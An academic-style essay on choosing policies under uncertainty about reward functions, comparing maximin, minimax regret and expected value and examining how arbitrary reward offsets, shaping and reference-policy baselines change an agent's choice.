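Bargaining theorists can do without comparing absolute levels if they measure each party's gain from a starting point. Their standard model has a set of payoffs that the parties can reach by agreement, and a disagreement point d, which gives the payoff d_i to party i if they fail to agree. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, introduced the egalitarian solution, which chooses the payoffs x that achieve

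max over x of min over i of (x_i − d_i).

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a country that wants to join the European Union. The two sides must agree on a tariff t between 0 and 1 that the country will charge on imports from the Union. The Union's payoff is 1 − t, the country's is t, and both get 0 if the talks fail. The egalitarian solution is a tariff of 1/2, which gives each side a gain of 1/2.

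If we add 100 to all the Union's payoffs, including its payoff from disagreement, the solution stays at 1/2. If we double the Union's payoffs instead, the gains are equal when 2(1 − t) = t, so the tariff rises to 2/3. So the solution depends on how the sides' gains compare in size, but not on where either payoff function has its zero. Kıbrıs presents Kalai's proof that this is the only solution with four properties: it never picks an agreement that both sides could improve on, it treats the sides alike when their positions are alike, it does not change when separate constants are added to the two sides' payoffs, and it never makes anyone worse off when more agreements become possible.

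Not every bargaining solution compares gains in this way. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) contrasts solutions that treat utilities as meaningless numbers with those, including Kalai's, that give them a concrete meaning such as willingness to pay. Interpreting reward as willingness to pay would support a common scale for reward functions but not a common zero, because what someone would pay for a change measures only the value of that change.

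A maximin agent that measures returns from a reference policy uses Kalai's formula, with the reference policy's returns as the disagreement point. The disagreement point matters in bargaining because either side can bring it about by refusing to agree, so a party with a good alternative gets a better deal. If the Union would get 0.4 without an agreement, equal gains require 0.6 − t = t, and the tariff falls to 0.3. But a reward hypothesis cannot refuse a policy, so the agent needs a different reason to treat the reference policy as equally good under every hypothesis.

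### Whether doing nothing is worth zero

The value of inaction can differ between hypotheses, even though inaction seems a natural default. Suppose a robot is standing outside a burning shed that contains a box of old letters. The robot can wait or rescue the box, and it doesn't know whether its owner cares about the letters. Under R_1, the letters are rubbish, so waiting is worth 0, and a rescue is worth −5 because it damages the robot. Under R_2, the letters are irreplaceable, so waiting is worth −100, and a rescue is worth −10 because the robot is damaged and some of the letters burn anyway.

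| | Wait | Rescue | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns under R_1 and R_2 | 0, −100 | −5, −10 | |
| Worst return | −100 | −10 | Rescue |
| Worst gain relative to waiting | 0 | −5 | Wait |
| Largest regret | 90 | 5 | Rescue |

If the robot can randomise, the first two choices stay the same, and minimax regret rescues the letters with probability 18/19.

If the robot measures value from inaction, it lets the letters burn. It sets the value of waiting to zero under both hypotheses, so it treats losing irreplaceable letters as no worse than losing rubbish. However much better a rescue is than waiting under R_2, the robot still waits, because a rescue is 5 units worse than waiting under R_1.

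Maximin on the original levels chooses the rescue even without a precise zero. Raising both returns under R_2 by less than 95 leaves the choice unchanged. The robot only needs to know that losing precious letters is worse than damaging itself to save rubbish, and most people would probably agree that it is.

But the levels in the table also depend on a reference point, the situation before the fire. They assign 0 to an owner with intact letters under both hypotheses. One could instead say that an owner with treasured letters starts out better off than one with a box of rubbish, and that losing the letters only brings the first owner down to the second's level. Waiting is then worth 0 under R_2 and a rescue is worth 90. The difference is still 90, but the worst returns are now 0 for waiting and −5 for a rescue, so maximin selects waiting and the letters burn. Both descriptions seem reasonable,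 and the owner would treat the letters the same way under either.

The example is a stronger argument against using inaction as the zero than for comparing levels, because minimax regret also chooses to rescue the letters and uses only differences. Maximin on the original levels and minimax regret disagree if the fire is so advanced that a rescue would save almost nothing and is worth −98 under R_2 instead of −10. Maximin still chooses the rescue, because −98 is better than −100. For a robot that cannot randomise, minimax regret chooses to wait, because a rescue risks wasting 5 and waiting risks losing only 2.

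If R_1 and R_2 were two people, some would defend the rescue by arguing that a small benefit to someone in a terrible position matters more than a larger cost to someone comfortable. That argument is harder to make when R_1 and R_2 are two hypotheses about one owner. R_2 is supposed to include everything that matters to the owner if the letters are precious, and the rescue is worth only 2 under R_2.

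### Evidence that could fix levels

Absolute ratings are the most direct evidence about levels of value. Suppose someone tries policy A in the earlier example and rates it 7 on a scale whose points match the units of reward. Any hypothesis that fits this rating must give A a return of 7. The returns under R_1 and R_2 are then 7 and 7 for A, 3 and 13 for B, and −3 and 15 for C. These levels can be compared across hypotheses because they predict ratings. Maximin picks A, which guarantees a rating of 7.

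But if the person had tried B or C instead and given it 7, maximin would have picked that policy. A single rating fixes the zero by making the rated policy the reference policy, so maximin favours whichever policy the person happened to try. A second rating could remove the problem by identifying the right hypothesis. If the person gives B a 3, R_1 fits and R_2 doesn't, and the agent no longer needs a worst-case rule. Accurate ratings of a few well-chosen policies may settle which reward function is right before the comparison of levels matters much.

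Real ratings are noisy, and people may not use the scale as the agent assumes. Someone who rates a meal against what they expected, or against the best dish on the menu, reports a difference. If the agent read such ratings as levels, its zero would depend on the person's expectations or on the menu.

The comparisons with an empty fragment that Skalse and colleagues considered can also appear to reveal levels, because they can show how much better a transition is than the empty fragment. But using them to compare levels across hypotheses assumes that the empty fragment is equally good under every hypothesis, and the burning shed example shows how much can depend on such an assumption.

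A person could also compare hypotheses directly, for example by saying that getting A if R_1 is right would be as good as getting C if R_2 is right. The 10 under R_1 would then equal the 8 under R_2, which requires an offset of 2 on R_1 and leads to the minimax regret choice. If they said instead that B would be equally good under both, the original zeros would need no adjustment and maximin would pick B. Since only differences between offsets matter, n hypotheses need n − 1 independent statements of this kind. More statements would let the agent check whether the answers are consistent.

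To answer such questions, people must imagine wanting different things and then judge which life would be better. Their answers are the kind of preference beyond choice that Baccelli describes, and no later behaviour under a single hypothesis could show them to be wrong. An owner who is present to say whether losing precious letters is worse than damaging the robot for the sake of rubbish could instead say whether the letters are precious. So the agent would have to ask about levels in advance, in terms general enough to cover situations nobody has foreseen.

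A rough comparison of levels may be enough when much more is at stake under one hypothesis than under the other. The robot at the shed could be wrong by up to 95 about the level of R_2 and still make the same choice. More generally, if two hypotheses have the right scales and the agent misjudges the difference between their zeros by 3, it loses at most 3 in worst-case return, by the earlier bound. However, the bound assumes that a correct difference exists.

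## The objection to worst-case choice, premise by premise

Ratings, or direct comparisons between hypotheses, could give an agent's reward hypotheses a common zero, but many agents have neither. The case against maximin for such an agent has four steps:

1. The evidence fixes each reward only up to potential shaping.
2. A rule should not change its choice when we replace a hypothesis with one that no evidence could tell from it.
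3. Maximin over returns does change its choice.
4. So maximin is not an acceptable rule for such hypotheses.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues come close to making this argument. They point out that the zero of a feature is typically arbitrary and call it clearly undesirable for a robot's plan to depend on that choice of zero. But they keep worst-case planning and add a baseline, so they would accept the three premises only for maximin over raw returns.

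### Whether the evidence leaves the zero open

Whether premise 1 holds depends on the kind of evidence. Demonstrations and comparisons of whole trajectories leave the offset open, while reports of exact returns fix it. Combining sources helps only if one of them rules out a change that the others allow. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources with different gaps reveal more together than either does alone, but note that most sources seem to have similar gaps when the environment stays the same. Neither demonstrations nor such comparisons can detect a potential that is equal at all start states, so no amount of both would fix the offset, though adding one exact return to the comparisons would fix it.

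Some rewards have a natural zero even without such data. Puppe and Schlag describe a firm that must set its price without knowing its rival's. Each unit costs 1 to make, and a single customer will pay up to 4. The firm earns 0 whenever the rival undercuts it, and this 0 means the same thing whatever the rival charges, because the firm always counts its profit in the same money. The firm would have no reason to add 10 to its profits for just one of the rival's possible prices, so the objection doesn't apply if it uses maximin here.

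Reward hypotheses are different, because they disagree about what is worth having. Suppose a robot runs a shop for an owner who may care only about profit (R_1) or only about saving customers time (R_2), and policies A, B and C have the same returns as before (10 and 0, 6 and 6, and 0 and 8 under R_1 and R_2 respectively). Breaking even is a natural zero for profit, and saving no time is a natural zero for convenience, but that doesn't make breaking even as good for the first kind of owner as saving no time is for the second.

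Profit also has more than one natural zero. If the shop pays 7 in rent whether or not it opens, closing it gives a profit of −7. If we measure profit relative to closing instead of breaking even, every return under R_1 rises by 7. C then has returns of 7 and 8, and maximin picks it over B, whose worst return is still 6.

Puppe and Schlag note that economic problems often include an outside option, or insurance, that is available in every state, which gives the states some payoffs in common. An insurance payment can give reward hypotheses a common payoff only if we already know the money is equally valuable under each of them, which requires level comparability.

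If every reward has its own natural zero, premise 1 is strictly false. The argument needs only a small change, though, because maximin depends on the difference between the zeros, which can be undetermined even when each zero is meaningful by itself. With this change, premise 1 holds for rewards learned from demonstrations or from preferences between complete trajectories. It fails when some evidence, such as ratings on one agreed scale, fixes the levels of all the hypotheses relative to one another.

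### Whether indistinguishable rewards are interchangeable

A defender of maximin could argue that R_1 and its shaped copy are interchangeable when an agent optimises one reward alone, but not when it compares either one with R_2. Similarly, a clock that is an hour fast is as good as any other for timing an egg, but not for comparing its time with a second clock's.

Skalse and colleagues define when a use of a reward tolerates the ambiguity of a data source. They model the use as a function g, which takes a reward and gives an output, such as an optimal policy. The use tolerates the ambiguity if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same output. Finding an optimal policy tolerates an unknown offset. They define tolerance for one reward at a time, but we can extend it to maximin by keeping R_2 fixed and letting g(R) be the maximin policy for the pair R and R_2. In the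 A, B, C example, g gives B for R_1 and A for the copy with Φ_1 = 10. Maximin therefore doesn't tolerate an unknown offset, and the defender is right that the two rewards are not equivalent as members of a set.

However, if a use of the data gives different results for reward functions that fit the data equally well, the data may not contain enough information for that use. A clock that is an hour fast causes trouble because there is a correct time. Similarly, the difference between R_1 and its copy should affect the choice only if some fact makes one offset correct and the other wrong.

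If there is a fact about which offset is right and evidence can bear on it, the two rewards are distinguishable, and the agent should look for that evidence. If there is such a fact but no evidence can bear on it, the agent is as ignorant of the offset as it is of which hypothesis is right. An agent cautious enough to use maximin should then consider every offset, and all policies tie. If there is no such fact, the choice between A and B depends only on how somebody wrote the reward function. None of these cases gives the agent a reason to use maximin with the offset it happens to have.

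Premise 2 is still too strong if "no evidence" means no evidence of the kind the agent has. Suppose demonstrations show only that A is optimal under R_1. Returns of 10, 6 and 0 for A, B and C are consistent with this, and so are returns of 10, 1 and 0. Changing from the first set to the second raises B's regret under R_1 from 4 to 9, so minimax regret switches from B to A, whose largest regret is 8. Premise 2 would then count against minimax regret too.

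But a person's choices could distinguish these two versions of R_1. Offered a choice between B and an even chance of A or C, the person would take B under the first version and the gamble under the second. No choice between complete policies, or between gambles over them, could reveal an offset. A more defensible version of premise 2 is therefore that a rule should not depend on differences that no such choice could reveal, unless some other fact gives them meaning.

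An agent using minimax regret can also handle this kind of ignorance by including every version in the set. If B's return under R_1 could be anything from 0 to 10, an agent that cannot randomise picks A, because B and C could each have a regret of 10.

Puppe and Schlag's doubts about column linearity have less force against this version of premise 2. Column linearity covers real bonuses and penalties as well as changes in notation, so someone can reject it in general and still accept that rewriting R_1 should change nothing.

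Maskin also derives a rule that ignores offsets, without assuming column linearity. He assumes that adding a state in which all options are equally good does not change the choice. He also assumes a consistent ranking, continuity, indifference to labels, Milnor's weaker linearity condition, and that an option is never chosen if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Only expected value with equal probabilities satisfies all these conditions. A defender of maximin who rejects column linearity therefore has to reject at least one of these conditions too.

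### When the choice changes

Premise 3 is false for long-run average reward, which potentials don't affect. For discounted returns, shaping doesn't change the choice if all the potentials have the same average over start states. If the offsets differ only slightly, shaping can lower the worst-case return only by a limited amount.

Shaping is also harmless if one policy is optimal under every hypothesis. That policy's return is at least as high as any other's under each hypothesis, before and after shaping, so it is always a maximin choice, though it may be tied. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the tolerance test of Skalse and colleagues is this strict, since all the rewards that fit the data must lead to the same choice. They consider it too strict because even a small disagreement counts as a failure. Their own test requires only one policy whose loss is small under every reward.

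They illustrate the difference with two rewards, r_1 and r_2, and three actions. The table sets the small quantity in their example to 0.01 and adds a version of r_2 with an offset of 1.

| Action | Return under r_1 | Return under r_2 | Return under r_2 with an offset of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a_1 | 1 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| a_2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a_3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The two rewards have different optimal actions, but a_1 is never more than 0.01 below the best. Minimax regret picks a_1 with a probability of about 0.99. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that an even mixture of a_1 and a_2 would be better than a_1, but the mixture would lose 0.5 under r_1.

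Without shaping, maximin picks the same mixture as minimax regret, because the best return is 1 under both rewards. With the offset, it picks a_2, even if it can randomise, because any chance of a_1 makes the return under r_2 negative. It gives up 1 under r_1 to avoid losing 0.01 under r_2. So an offset can change maximin's choice even when some policy is nearly optimal under every hypothesis.

A stronger kind of agreement does. Suppose no two hypotheses in a finite set disagree by more than ε about the difference in return between any two policies. Then the maximin policy has a regret of at most ε under every hypothesis, whatever the offsets. This is a derivation, not a published theorem. Let π be the maximin policy after shaping, let π' be any rival, and let j be the hypothesis that gives π' its lowest shaped return. Then

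J_j(π) − c_j ≥ min over i of [J_i(π) − c_i] ≥ min over i of [J_i(π') − c_i] = J_j(π') − c_j.

So π does at least as well as π' under hypothesis j. Under any other hypothesis, the difference between them can shift towards π' by at most ε, so π' can beat π by at most ε.

With r_1 and r_2, the largest disagreement is 1.01, since a_1 beats a_2 by 1 under r_1 and loses to it by 0.01 under r_2. The actual regret of 1 is almost as large as the bound allows. In the A, B, C example, the bound is 18, which is too large to be useful. An unknown offset is therefore dangerous only when the hypotheses disagree substantially about how much better some policies are than others, which is also when an agent has most reason to want a cautious rule.

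### Whether expected value has the same problem

Choices between gambles reveal neither the offset of a reward nor its scale. A defender of maximin could therefore reply that if depending on something choices cannot reveal disqualifies maximin, it seems to disqualify maximin's main rivals too. Expected value and minimax regret both depend on scale. With equal probabilities, A, B and C have expected returns of 5, 6 and 4. Multiplying R_2 by ten changes these to 5, 33 and 40, so the choice moves from B to C. The minimax regret choice also moves from B to C.

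Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, uses this strategy against a different objection. Critics of giving every state equal probability object that the result depends on how finely we divide the states, just as the choice moved from B to A when we added a shaped copy of R_1.

Gustafsson replies that every plausible rule depends on the division of states. His proof uses three options:

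| Option | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| o_1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| o_2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| o_3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

States 2a and 2b come from splitting one state in which o_1 was worth 1 and o_2 was worth 2. Before the split, o_1 and o_2 were mirror images, so they were equally good. If neither splitting states nor adding o_3 to the menu makes a difference, they are still equally good. Options o_2 and o_3 are also mirror images, with states 1 and 2b exchanged, so they are equally good too. That makes o_1 and o_3 equally good. But o_3 is never worse than o_1 and is better in state 2a, so it should be the better option. These assumptions can't all be true, and Gustafsson thinks we should reject the one that splitting states never matters.

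No such proof is available for offsets, because they don't affect choices made by expected value or minimax regret. The reply has to rely on scale, and evidence often constrains scale and offset differently. For example, noisy comparisons of whole trajectories don't determine the offset, but they determine the scale if the agent knows how the person's errors depend on the difference in return.

This advantage depends on knowing how sensitive the person is to differences in return, because doubling all the returns and halving the person's sensitivity would leave the predicted choices the same. It also depends on a lead of the same size mattering equally under each hypothesis. Where these assumptions fail, expected value and minimax regret have a problem of their own.

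Even then, maximin needs more information than minimax regret or expected value. With n hypotheses, minimax regret needs n − 1 ratios between their scales. Expected value needs n − 1 ratios between weights. Each weight combines a probability with a scale, since multiplying R_2 by ten has the same effect as making it ten times as probable relative to R_1. Maximin needs n − 1 ratios between scales plus n − 1 differences between offsets.

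A rule could also avoid depending on either scale or offset by rescaling each hypothesis so that its best available policy scores 1 and its worst scores 0, and then adding up each policy's scores. B would win with 1.35, against 1 each for A and C, however we shaped or rescaled R_1 and R_2. The drawback is that the scores depend on which policies are available.

Gustafsson claims only that the problem of dividing up states affects everyone, not that his proof solves it. The reply about scale achieves less, because it shows that some evidence would leave several rules without a justified answer but gives no reason to trust maximin's answer.

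### Keeping the worst case but measuring regret

Someone who wants to plan for the worst case can accept the whole argument and switch to minimax regret. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with worst-case choice. The two rules agree only in special cases, such as the r_1 and r_2 example before shaping.

The switch has a basis in the axioms. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that the independence axiom holds for minimax regret but not for maximin.

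*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) notes that regret depends on the menu of available options. Apart from this, the main drawback of minimax regret is that it guarantees no minimum return. Suppose ratings have fixed a common zero, and the person finds any return below it unacceptable. Policy X returns 100 under R_1 and −5 under R_2, and policy Y returns 10 under both. The largest regret is 15 for X and 90 for Y, so minimax regret picks X, although Y would have guaranteed an acceptable return. If the agent can randomise, it picks X with probability 6/7, and its expected return under R_2 is still negative.

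Minimax regret ignores reward levels, which helps when the information in them is spurious but discards something useful when it is real. It therefore resolves the objection only for hypotheses without a common zero, which are the ones the objection covers.

Gustafsson mentions another flaw of minimax regret. Like maximin, it can rank a policy equal to one that is never better and sometimes worse. For example, B would tie with a policy that had returns of 6 and 5, because both would have a largest regret of 4.

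### Choosing a baseline instead of discovering one

A cautious designer could also keep maximin and choose a reference policy whose return counts as zero under every candidate reward function. Subtracting that return cancels every offset, so premise 3 no longer applies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this position when they say that the right baseline will depend on the situation.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the choice even more explicitly. They let the reference for measuring the worst case be any known distribution over trajectories, but recommend the distribution that produced one of the two trajectories in each comparison. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such a reference essential, because preferences reveal only differences in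 reward.

If a policy's worst-case lead over the reference is positive, the policy beats the reference under every hypothesis, whatever the zeros and scales of the rewards. This gives a chosen baseline a meaning that an accidental offset lacks. The choice of baseline can still be called arbitrary, since a designer can obtain any weakly Pareto-optimal policy by making it the reference.

For example, suppose the reference is the mediocre demonstrator, with returns of 3 and 4. B beats it under both hypotheses. Multiplying R_2 by ten makes the best choice a mixture that picks A with probability of about 0.27 and B otherwise, and this mixture also beats the reference under both hypotheses. The scale therefore affects which improvement on the reference the agent picks, but any scale still yields an improvement. A designer can therefore promise that a new system will be no worse than the present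 one, whichever hypothesis is right, without comparing levels of value.

How good the guarantee is depends on the baseline. The robot stayed outside the burning shed because its baseline was inaction, and its designer could not have predicted this from any theorem about shaping. Whoever chooses a baseline has to justify it by its likely consequences, as with a speed limit. They may reasonably favour the present system if it works well and mistakes are hard to reverse, but they have much less reason to do so if it is already doing harm.

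How much the choice of reference policy matters depends on how much the hypotheses disagree. Subtracting the reference policy's return under each hypothesis is a way of choosing offsets, so the earlier bound applies: if the hypotheses disagree by at most ε about the difference in return between any two policies, no choice of reference can lead to a regret above ε. In the setting that Zhan and colleagues study, more data about the relevant trajectories brings the remaining reward functions closer together on these differences, so the reference matters less. If no amount of data can settle a large disagreement, such as the one between R_1 and R_2, the reference continues to determine which policy the agent picks.
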